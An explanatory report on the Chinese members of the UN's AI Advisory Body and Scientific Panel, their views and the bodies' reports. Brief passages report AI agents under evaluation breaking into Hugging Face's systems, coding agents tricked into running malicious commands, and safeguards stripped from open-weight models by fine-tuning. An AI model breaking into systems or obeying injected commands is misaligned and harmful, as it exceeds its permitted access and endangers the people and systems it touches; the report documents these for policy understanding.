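# Chinese members of the UN's AI advisory body and scientific panel

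## The two UN bodies and their four Chinese members

The United Nations has set up two expert groups on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, and two people from China have sat on each. The first group was the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), which spent a year working out how countries might govern AI together. The second is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), which started work in 2026 and assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The four members are, with family names first:

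- Zeng Yi, Advisory Body: professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directed a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the time of his appointment.
- Zhang Linghan, Advisory Body: professor of data law at the China University of Political Science and Law.
- Wang Jian, Scientific Panel: founder of Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing business of the Alibaba group, and director of the research institute Zhejiang Lab.
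- Song Haitao, Scientific Panel: president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to Fudan University, with a background in industrial uses of AI and in policy.

"Chinese" here means that the UN lists these people under China. The UN does not assign countries by employer. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists James Manyika of Google under Zimbabwe and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft under New Zealand. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Hoda Heidari, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, under Iran. The distinction makes little difference for the four Chinese members, who all held posts in China when they joined. Members of both bodies serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer.

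### The Advisory Body, 2023–24

Secretary-General António Guterres announced the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, three years after he first proposed one in a plan for digital cooperation. He chose the members from nominations by governments and a public call for candidates. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives the membership as 39 people from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They included officials, politicians, professors and company executives, among them the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, was also a member.

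The task was policy advice, on a tight schedule. Under its terms of reference the group owed the Secretary-General a first report by the end of 2023, with a high-level analysis of the options for governing AI internationally. A second was due by 31 August 2024, and that one could go as far as a detailed plan for a new international AI agency. The group published its interim report in December 2023 and its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024. In between, according to slides that carry the same title, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore and held more than 40 working-group meetings. (The slides also give a lower figure for the field of candidates, 1,800 or more nominees from 128 countries. On either count about one candidate in fifty got a seat.)

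The members decided against recommending an agency for the time being. They made seven smaller proposals instead:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a regular policy dialogue between governments and other interested parties
3. an exchange for technical standards
4. a network for capacity-building, meaning help for countries to gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI
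5. a global fund for AI
6. a common framework for AI training data
7. a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

The Advisory Body's work ended with that report. Its terms of reference had allowed the Secretary-General to extend its initial year, but the UN now describes it as a temporary group that concluded in 2024. Any biography that still lists Zeng or Zhang as a current member is therefore out of date.

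### From a recommendation to a resolution

Governments took up the first two proposals three days after the final report came out. On 22 September 2024, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation attached to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. In paragraph 56, they committed to a scientific panel on AI "with balanced geographic representation" and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Three days is too short to negotiate such a commitment from scratch, but the Advisory Body had been briefing member states since January 2024, when it presented its interim report to them, so the final text is unlikely to have surprised them.

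The Compact settled little beyond the principle of having a panel. Costa Rica and Spain led further talks in 2025 on how many members it would have, who would pick them and how long they would serve. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* starts with an informal consultation on 17 January, followed by a first full draft on 19 March and a fifth reading of that draft by 12 May. Selection was one of the disputed issues. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that his side wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any opening for government influence.

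On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The resolution created both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Its selection rules for the Panel are something of a compromise. Anyone could apply, and the Secretary-General would draw up the list, but he had to give "due consideration" to candidates put forward by governments, and the Assembly would make the appointments.

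In this process, governments kept the annual scientific report from the Advisory Body's design but changed other parts. They replaced the quarterly research digests that Zeng, Zhang and their colleagues had recommended with thematic briefs, which the Scientific Panel may issue when it sees a need. They also reduced the policy dialogue from two meetings a year to one, of at most two days. The resolution narrowed the scope by confining both new institutions to the non-military domain. The Advisory Body had worked under no such restriction. It held three of its expert sessions on peace and security, and its final report discusses autonomous weapons.

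The Global Dialogue is the Scientific Panel's political counterpart, where governments meet with companies, researchers and civil society to compare approaches to AI governance. The agenda includes safety, human rights, capacity-building and open AI models. The Dialogue has no power to regulate. The Panel presents its annual report at each session, so that governments work from the same evidence whether or not they have AI laboratories of their own. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. The second, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have more at stake. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea, must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on priority areas for international AI governance.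 The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

### The Scientific Panel, since 2026

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. They synthesize existing research on AI rather than carry out new studies, and they publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means they can tell governments what the evidence shows about a risk but not which law to pass. The Panel's *FAQ* says that it sets no rules and enforces no standards.

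The Advisory Body cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a precedent. The new scientific panel works much faster than the IPCC, whose assessment cycles take six to seven years.

The UN ran an open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the candidates. The resolution's first criterion was outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, followed by an interdisciplinary perspective, regional and gender balance, and a mix of countries at different levels of technological development. The resolution also excludes UN employees, which would have ruled out Gill, who instead coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat.

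No more than two members of the scientific panel may share a nationality or an affiliation. When Guterres published his list of 40 members on 4 February 2026, only China, Germany and the United States had reached the nationality limit, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Another 34 countries had one member each. China therefore has as many seats as any country can have, and its share is almost the same as on the Advisory Body, where it had two of 39. The Advisory Body's terms of reference set no such limit, and three of its members were listed under the United States, one more than on the panel.

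The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against; Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Some Chinese accounts, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University's, date the decision to 13 February, presumably because an afternoon meeting in New York falls after midnight in China. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, delegates voted on the list as a whole, so the tally measures governments' support for the Scientific Panel and its membership in general, not their views of Wang or Song individually.

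The members' terms began that same day and end on 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, and Ressa is a journalist who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

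The Scientific Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Geneva session, with findings in seven areas ranging from the science of AI to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A full report is due in 2027. The first thematic brief followed on 21 September. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief is about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

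### What changed between the two bodies

| | Advisory Body | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the members | The Secretary-General | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Size | 39 | 40 |
| Ceiling per nationality | None in its terms of reference | Two |
| Task | Policy advice on international AI governance | Scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain |
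| Duration | Twelve months from 26 October 2023 | Standing body; first members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 |
| Output | Interim report (December 2023) and final report (September 2024) | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
| Members listed under China | Zeng Yi, Zhang Linghan | Wang Jian, Song Haitao |

The table calls the Scientific Panel "standing", and its members' terms run to 2029. However, the resolution allows the General Assembly to decide at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact whether the mandates of the Panel and the Global Dialogue continue.

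The difference in task matters most when reading the reports that the four people put their names to. Zeng and Zhang joined in recommending what governments should do, including which institutions to create. Wang and Song belong to a body that may describe evidence but must leave policy choices to others. A comparison of the two pairs has to allow for the difference between a recommendation on regulation in the 2024 report and a description of risk in the 2026 one.

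None of the Advisory Body's 39 members, including Zeng and Zhang, is among the Scientific Panel's 40. Because the turnover was complete, the membership lists give little support for reading significance into the change from a brain-inspired AI researcher and a law professor to the founder of a cloud-computing business and the head of an applied AI institute. The resolution did not disqualify Zeng or Zhang, and it is unclear whether either applied. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres described the review of candidates in general terms and gave no reasons for individual choices.

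The Scientific Panel's membership has been stable since its members were appointed. On 21 September 2026, the panel still said it had 40 members, and its website still listed both Wang and Song. No resignation or replacement was known by early December 2026.

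## Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan on the Advisory Body, 2023–24

Zeng Yi briefed the UN Security Council on AI three months before he joined the Advisory Body. Zhang Linghan, a specialist in Chinese law, helped draft a proposed AI statute for China during her year on the body. Both have argued for governing AI through the UN, though Zeng puts much more weight on the possibility of catastrophe.

### Zeng Yi and his case to the Security Council

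Zeng's laboratory is part of the Academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing. It works on brain-inspired AI, which uses ideas from how brains are organised and how they learn to design AI systems. Zeng also works on ethics, and in May 2019 he led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles, an initiative on the research, governance and long-term planning of AI. Its stated aim was AI that benefits both humankind and nature, and Zeng has continued to pair the two.

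His newer posts are in safety. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI, gives him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also founded a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", which means keeping AI that surpasses people in line with human interests. According to UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*, he is a non-resident senior fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute and sits on a national AI governance committee in China. (A US-based AI safety researcher also publishes as Yi Zeng. They are different people.)

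Zeng set out his position most fully for a general audience when he briefed the Security Council on 18 July 2023. The published text of the briefing, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023), argues that current AI systems process information without understanding it. Zeng concludes that they cannot be responsible agents, so people should not hand them decisions for which somebody has to answer. He names three such decisions: taking human life, negotiating between states and using nuclear weapons. He says human control of weapons must be "sufficient, effective and responsible", which requires more than a person somewhere in the chain of command, and he warns against systems that give operators more information than they can handle.

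The weak step in Zeng's argument is from "no understanding" to "no trust". People trust autopilots, which understand nothing, because engineers have shown that they work. But Zeng's conclusion about nuclear weapons depends only on his point about responsibility, that nobody can hold a machine to account for a launch, however well it performs in tests. His demand for human control therefore still holds as AI improves, even though his description of the 2023 systems was bound to become outdated.

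Zeng also told the Council that AI should never mislead people about what it is. He objected to chat systems that write "I think" or "I suggest", because in his view there is no "I" in them. His complaint was about how companies design their products. He did not raise in the briefing a concern many safety researchers have, that a model could hide its aims from the people who train it.

Zeng spoke bluntly about the risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. In the near term, he said, people have no defence against AI systems that exploit human weaknesses, and those systems do not understand life or death. In the long term, people have not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and finding one may take decades. As a remedy, he suggested that people may have to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment, presumably because a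 more capable mind would draw conclusions from their conduct. This suggestion is unusual, since much technical work on the problem looks for ways to control a system or shape its goals. Zeng called the research behind his suggestion preliminary and did not explain to the Council how it would work.

His institutional proposals were more conventional. He wanted the UN to play the central role in a framework for developing and governing AI. He also asked the Security Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security, because he thought experts working on scientific and technical questions would agree more easily and could then help governments decide.

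By 2025 he described a less central role for the UN. "We cannot expect one platform to solve all problems," he told a Chinese state broadcaster (CGTN, *Expert*, 2025). He said groups such as the G20 and BRICS would handle their own challenges, and the UN would inspire each of them to contribute to the whole. A month later he presented a report that he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had led for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. According to China Daily (2025), they called for a UN-centred system of AI safety and governance, with coordinated responses to risk, help for countries that lack capacity, and stronger compliance review and oversight.

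The two statements are consistent if the UN coordinates and other organisations do most of the work. They are harder to reconcile if the UN itself checks compliance, because reviewing others' conduct takes much more authority than inspiring them. The published summary does not specify who would carry out the reviews.

### The AGILE Index

Zeng has also tried to measure how well countries govern AI. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, score 40 countries on the principle that the level of governance should match the level of AI development. They use 43 indicators, grouped into four pillars:

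- **AI development:** research, computing infrastructure and industry.
- **Governance environment:** exposure to AI incidents, and how ready the government is in general.
- **Governance instruments:** strategies, laws, standards and participation in international agreements.
- **Effectiveness:** public understanding and trust, inclusion, openness of models and data, and research on governance.

In the basic version of the scoring, a country scores 50 on an indicator if it is at the average and 75 if it is one standard deviation above, with limits at 0 and 100. Each pillar score is the average of its indicator scores, and the total is the average of the four pillar scores.

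China ranked first and the United States second, reversing their order in the first edition, which covered 14 countries in February 2024. Zeng and colleagues attribute the change mainly to looser American policy, above all the repeal of President Biden's executive order on safe AI, and to steadier Chinese policy.

That explanation does not match their scoring rules. On the relevant indicator, a country gets 100 points for a general AI law in force, 50 for a draft, and 0 for neither. Executive orders count as law, so the repeal should have lowered the United States' score. Yet the appendix that sets out this rule still uses the United States as its example of a country that gets the full 100. The July 2025 text was a pre-release version, and one of the two passages may be out of date.

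A bigger limitation is that the ranking is better evidence of how much AI activity and AI policy a country has than of how well it controls the technology. Several of the legal indicators are all-or-nothing, so a country gets 100 points for having a national strategy, or a law on a field such as self-driving cars, whether or not anybody enforces it. A quarter of the total score measures the size and strength of a country's AI sector, which helps China and the United States regardless of how they govern AI.

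A national research programme and Beijing's science commission paid for AGILE, which ranks China first. That is a reason to check its published method, but not much of a reason to assume the result was fixed, because the same group of institutes produced the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), whose chart of overall scores places the United States and the United Kingdom above China. That index also has a pillar for existential safety, which AGILE lacks.

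Some findings depend less on the weighting. Recorded AI incidents roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to OECD data. Rich countries averaged 58 for governance instruments and poorer countries 38, but the two groups scored almost the same on governance environment, at 71 and 72. Only 14.7% of AI governance papers had authors from more than one of the 40 countries. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) presents the index as the latest of several, useful for comparing countries' legal frameworks, institutions and safeguards.

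China can earn at most half marks on one indicator because it has no general AI law in force. Zeng and colleagues count it among more than ten countries still drafting one. Zhang has been working on what such a law should contain.

### Zhang Linghan and the scholars' draft

Zhang, a specialist in data and algorithm law, had become dean of her university's School of Artificial Intelligence and Law by February 2026.

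China already has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. In the Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), Zhang described these rules as built on data, algorithms and computing power. China had not yet decided whether to add a general statute. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》* ("What kind of AI law does China need?", 2024), Zhang argues for a people-centred statute that aims to promote development. She wants it written in the style of "general provisions", with regulation suited to China's stage of development and improved step by step, because nobody can be sure where the technology is going.

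Academics had by then offered the legislature a complete draft AI law. According to Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), seven law schools wrote it with support from other universities and published it on 16 March 2024. The draft had no official force, but it was timely because the State Council, China's cabinet, had put an AI law on its legislative plan for 2023. The Global Times named Zhang as one of the draft's leading scholars, though it is unclear which articles she wrote.

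In CSET's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, Article 3 of the draft requires AI development to be people-centred and to respect personal freedom and dignity. It also makes developers, providers and users all responsible for preventing and controlling ethical risks. The duty on users is notable because they have far less control over a model than the company that trained it. Another provision promotes digital literacy so that people who use AI can help contain its security risks. The draft also singles out "critical AI" for supervision, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation.

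Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare the scholars' draft with another expert proposal, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law. They call the model law centralised and precautionary and the scholars' draft flexible and tiered. The difference reflects whether a legislator is more worried about harm from AI or about lost progress. Chinese lawyers were divided on this too. In a journal symposium to which Zhang contributed (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, in *人工智能法*, "Artificial Intelligence Law"), the editors noted that most academics now favoured faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. The opening contribution gives safety and development equal weight, while Zhang's paper treats development as the goal. In October 2024 AGORA still listed the scholars' draft as proposed and not enacted.

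Zhang's international views are more cautious than Zeng's. In the November 2023 interview she recommended that China, the United States and Europe cooperate where they already agreed, such as on watermarks for AI-generated content and assessments before release, which Beijing and Washington both wanted. She thought it too early to say what kind of international regulator might emerge, but expected UN mechanisms to have the best chance of winning consensus. When the Global Times asked why Chinese experts spoke less about the dangers of advanced AI than Western ones, she answered that China was still a follower in the industry, and added that it had always paid attention to security in its laws. That description of Chinese experts did not fit Zeng, who had told the Security Council about the risk of human extinction four months earlier.

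Her most distinctive argument was that a model can carry different risks in different languages, because insults, slang and sarcasm do not translate exactly from English. She described chatbots as translating automatically between languages, which is a loose account of how they work. But a developer who has tested a model only in English still knows little about how it behaves in Chinese.

In February 2026, more than a year after the Advisory Body had finished, Zhang said its successor, the Scientific Panel, would give policymakers everywhere an objective and rigorous assessment of the state of AI (Li 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). In a global AI crisis, she said, the panel would also use its network to identify the key parties quickly and activate a coordinated response.

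The first of these is the Panel's mandate, but the second goes well beyond it. Li is paraphrasing Zhang, who may have meant something looser, such as a network of experts whom governments could call. Zhang's colleagues on the Advisory Body had not designed the Panel for crises. They wanted governments to share information about serious AI incidents voluntarily at the policy dialogue, and they listed emergency response among the functions that the world might need later. The Panel responded to the Hugging Face break-in with a written brief.

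### From the interim report to the seven recommendations

The members had about two months to produce their first text, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023). It sets out five principles: institutions should govern AI inclusively, in the public interest, in step with data governance, through universal cooperation among many kinds of participants, and on the basis of the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments. It also describes functions that might be needed at the international level.

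The advisory body then held 18 consultation sessions on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, and received over 250 written submissions. In May 2024 the UN surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries about AI risks.

The final report turned this into a diagnosis and a set of remedies. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, among them the G7 and G20 statements and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. It found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Seven belonged to all: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not in that inner group, so a larger role for the UN suited it as well as the many countries outside altogether. Each of the seven recommendations has a specific job:

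1. **Scientific panel:** publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with extra reports when new risks emerge.
2. **Policy dialogue:** let governments and others compare their approaches and share information about serious incidents.
3. **Standards exchange:** keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, and find the gaps.
4. **Capacity development network:** connect training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and entrepreneurs.
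5. **Global fund:** collect money and donations in kind to pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools where countries cannot afford them.
6. **Data framework:** agree on principles for training data, including where it comes from, and on models for sharing it fairly.
7. **AI office:** support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

None of these bodies could compel a government or a company to do anything. The members defended this as realistic because large international institutions are hard to build. They also wrote that monitoring, verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew.

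### What can be traced to Zeng and Zhang

There is no known record of what Zeng or Zhang individually contributed to these texts, though either may have changed them in discussion. The members wrote that the final report "has many authors", and they agreed with it broadly without endorsing every point. Their membership list marks two co-chairs and two rapporteurs, and gives Zeng and Zhang no special function. The closest thing to an inside account is an interview Zhang gave in November 2023, in which she said that one of the group's roles was to offer suggestions for a possible global institution. The interview took place before the interim report was published, so it cannot show what she later argued for.

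Chinese views could also reach the advisory body in other ways. Staff of the UN technology envoy visited China from 9 to 12 April 2024 as part of the consultations, and 14 of the 348 experts in the risk survey were Chinese nationals, compared with 72 Americans. A passage that echoes a Chinese position could have come from any of these sources, or from a member of another nationality who held the same view.

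The similarity between Zeng's earlier proposal and the advisory body's recommendation of a scientific panel is weak evidence that he influenced it. In July 2023, Zeng asked the Security Council for a group of experts, arguing that experts reach consensus more easily than governments. Fourteen months later, he and 38 other members of the advisory body recommended an independent panel of experts to give governments a shared understanding of AI. The timing is consistent with Zeng having brought the idea with him, but his group would have served the Security Council and dealt with peace and security, while the recommended panel covers the whole field, with a strong focus on development. The members also named the UN's climate panel and its committee on atomic radiation as their models, and they didn't need Zeng to point out either one.

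There would be better evidence of influence if the text had adopted a view that few colleagues shared. Zeng's warning about extinction is the obvious candidate, but the text did not adopt it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI mentioned extinction as a fear it had heard in its consultations, with a footnote to a public statement on AI risk that Zeng had signed. The members then wrote that they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and that they would focus on near-term opportunities and risks.

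## Wang Jian and Song Haitao on the Scientific Panel, since 2026

Wang Jian and Song Haitao have both built careers turning computing research into products and services. Their public statements are mostly about who gets to use AI and for what. Wang focuses on open models, while Song talks more about robots, factories and cooperation among developing countries. The preliminary report they co-signed in July 2026 supports part of Wang's case for open models but also contains the main objection to it.

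### Wang Jian and the case for open weights

Wang, born in 1962, founded Alibaba Cloud and was its architect. According to KenaliTv's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* (2026), he was among the first to propose computing as a public service that customers would use much like electricity. He has directed Zhejiang Lab since July 2023, according to his biography from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

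Wang drew on a similar idea of shared computing in an argument he made during China's annual legislative session in March 2026, which Jiang reported in *China leads global AI development with its open-weight models* (2026). He said that "what really matters" is which country can contribute more to the world through AI, rather than the usual question of whether China or the United States is winning the AI race. He thought China was best placed to contribute because of its open-source approach.

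He then pointed out that what people call open source is usually open weights. With open weights, the developer publishes the trained model's numerical parameters so that others can run and adapt the model.

Finally, Wang argued that programmers who open their code give away mainly their own intellectual effort, while a developer who opens a large model also gives away the benefit of the money, computing power and electricity used to train it. He concluded that open weights go beyond the traditional logic of open source, and that China was in a sense defining how this stage of AI should proceed. He expected developing countries to benefit.

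Asking which country contributes most still ranks countries against each other, so the first step changes less than it seems to. Wang does not reject competition either. That same month he told Zhang Xiaoxu and other Global Times reporters that China and the United States now saw "the same sea", and that what mattered next was who swam faster. He seems to object to measuring the gap in months, because he thinks AI has not yet reached its equivalent of the first light bulb.

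His point about cost is correct but incomplete. A university that downloads a trained model does not have to pay to train one, but it still needs chips and electricity to run it, so open weights help least where computing power is scarcest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) similarly argues in its preliminary report that open models spread enormous computing costs over many developers and that sharing them reduces AI's total environmental impact.

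There is also evidence of demand. Jiang cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models had 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen made up most of the downloads of Chinese models. A Microsoft report put DeepSeek's market share at 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda, Niger and many other African countries.

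Wang did not mention misuse in the interview. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats it as the main cost of openness, and compares four ways of releasing a model:

| Type of model | What the developer publishes | Outside users' control | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | Greatest, but currently insufficient |
| Open-weight | Final weights, which others can adapt but not reproduce | Medium | Almost none |
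| Open-source | Weights and some of what others need to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development (rare) | The whole development process | Greatest | Almost none |

Open weights are both useful and dangerous because a developer cannot take them back. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own machines, and no foreign company can cut off its access to the model. But if a model turns out to be good at writing malware, nobody can withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on data they choose), and the developer cannot see them do it. The Panel considered it important to close this safety gap as open models gain capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure.

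Wang's case is therefore strongest for models that could do only limited harm in the wrong hands, and it gets weaker as models improve. Training resources are a poor measure of a country's contribution for the same reason, since more computing power tends to make a model both more useful and more dangerous. Closed models do not solve the problem, as the word "insufficient" in the table indicates. The objection is raised in China as well as in the West. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a favourable commentary, calls for stronger, institutionalised safeguards on open models.

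Wang is optimistic about jobs too. He compared AI with paper and electricity, which both led to new products and new kinds of work. The Panel's members agree about the history, noting that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. But they found no clear answer about AI's effect on jobs. One study found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

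### Scientific data and computing satellites

On 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Wang said that scientific data was driving a fundamental shift in AI. According to Yicai (2026), he thought the future lay in making such data a core component of foundation models, the large systems that many applications run on, rather than in building ever-bigger language models.

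The preliminary report provides some support for this. AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. But the Panel's members also expected larger foundation models in the short term, and language models have kept improving at technical work. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Wang may be right about fields where instruments produce data that looks nothing like text, but that does not mean language models are near their limit.

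Zhejiang Lab is already trying to process scientific data in orbit. It and its partners are building the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a network of satellites with onboard computers that can run AI models. The first 12 satellites launched on 14 May 2025. By March 2026, the team had deployed and tested 10 AI models and applications on them, and Wang told the Global Times that the lab and satellite companies planned to have more than 50 computing satellites in place in 2026. It is unclear whether they have met that target.

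Wang justified the project by saying that satellites already have trouble sending data down from 10,000 or 20,000 kilometres away. He said this would be almost impossible from 100,000 kilometres or more, so spacecraft would have to process the data themselves. He overstated the problem, because space probes return data from much farther away, though slowly. The volume of data is a better reason to process it in orbit, because a satellite that analyses its own images can send down a short result instead of the raw data. Wang also suggested forecasting the weather in orbit and expected this to be more accurate, although the more obvious gain is speed.

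Wang does not see electricity as an urgent constraint in China. He said the country had enough for its present computing capacity, and that developers could still make better models with the computers they had. Later, he said, better models would need more electricity and more computers.

### Song Haitao's work on robots, industry and BRICS

Song, born in 1986, set up the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2019 and is its president. The city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he studied, jointly support the institute, which is separate from the similarly named Shanghai AI Laboratory. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026), in its English translation, also calls him president of the university, but Ding Kuiling holds that post.

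Song specialises in moving AI into manufacturing. By August 2025 his institute had helped start more than 30 companies, which had raised over 6 billion yuan (about $835 million) from investors such as the battery maker CATL and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. That figure comes from Zhang Yushuo's (2025) interview with him, *Shanghai AI Institute Chief Song Haitao Sets Out China's Plan*, in which Song predicted that factories would be the centre of AI's commercial growth for the next five to 15 years. He also expected robots to become as common as cars and smartphones, with billions in use.

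Song co-leads a national working group on standards for humanoid robots, and his team has helped draft more than 100 Chinese and international standards. He was already working with a UN agency well before he joined the Scientific Panel, as head of a centre for industrial AI in Shanghai that the UN's industrial development agency, China's industry ministry and the city opened in 2024. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the centre works with more than 30 countries and leading research institutions, publishes guidelines on industrial AI and has contributed to a proposed international standard on the safety of humanoid robots.

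For China, he leads a working group on high-performance computing and AI within BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He gave the 2025 interview just after returning from Brazil, and said the country's investment in both fields had exceeded his expectations. He wanted China to help countries like Brazil build "sovereign AI", using open-source models that each partner would adapt to its own language, culture and security needs.

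The sovereignty of such a system would depend on what the partner controls. With open weights, Brazil could run a Chinese model on its own computers and keep using it even if relations with Beijing broke down, but it might not be able to build the next version. Song said that more than 90% of countries lack a complete chip supply chain, and that China and the United States together invest far more in AI than everyone else combined. The Panel's members describe the resulting risk in general terms, saying that countries that rely on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

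Song has said little in public about the Scientific Panel since his appointment, and has made no known comment, in Chinese or English, on how it works or what he contributed to its report. In July 2026 he gave a keynote in Shanghai as a Panel member, at an event that began the drafting of global guidelines on AI-driven industrial robots. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026), he described AI governance as moving from statements of principle to institutions that put them into practice.

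His description of governance is more hopeful than the one he co-signed weeks earlier. The Panel's members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that few measure real-world effects. They cite the AGILE Index, which Zeng Yi led, to support their point about missing measurements.

Song and Wang have also addressed a UN meeting as consultants to the UN for CAST, China's national science association. The Chinese speakers there covered AI in engineering, deep-space computing and disaster prevention, and presented Chinese uses of AI for the benefit of developing countries.

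### How the Panel wrote the preliminary report

The Panel had less than four months between its first meeting and publication. Its members met in person once, for a three-day plenary in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 online meetings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or in-kind support.

Yoshua Bengio explained the method to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members chose seven themes and formed a working group for each. They ranked the groups by where they thought their expertise would help most. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. After Madrid, at least one volunteer from every group joined an editorial team that handled urgent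 decisions.

The report lists the panel's 40 members without their working groups. It is unclear which groups Wang and Song joined, or whether either coordinated a group or sat on the editorial team.

### What the members found

According to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Governments need evidence to regulate well, but because of this gap, they may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until the evidence is firm.

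The findings cover seven areas:

- AI science: the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. One study found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months.
- Uses in science, health, education and agriculture: systems built for a specific task bring measurable gains where local services can act on the results. AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and a care network that already existed followed up.
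- The economy: forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of ten, and nobody yet knows whether gains on individual tasks will add up across an economy.
- Security, systems and the environment: attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. AI's use of energy and water is growing, without standard ways to report it.
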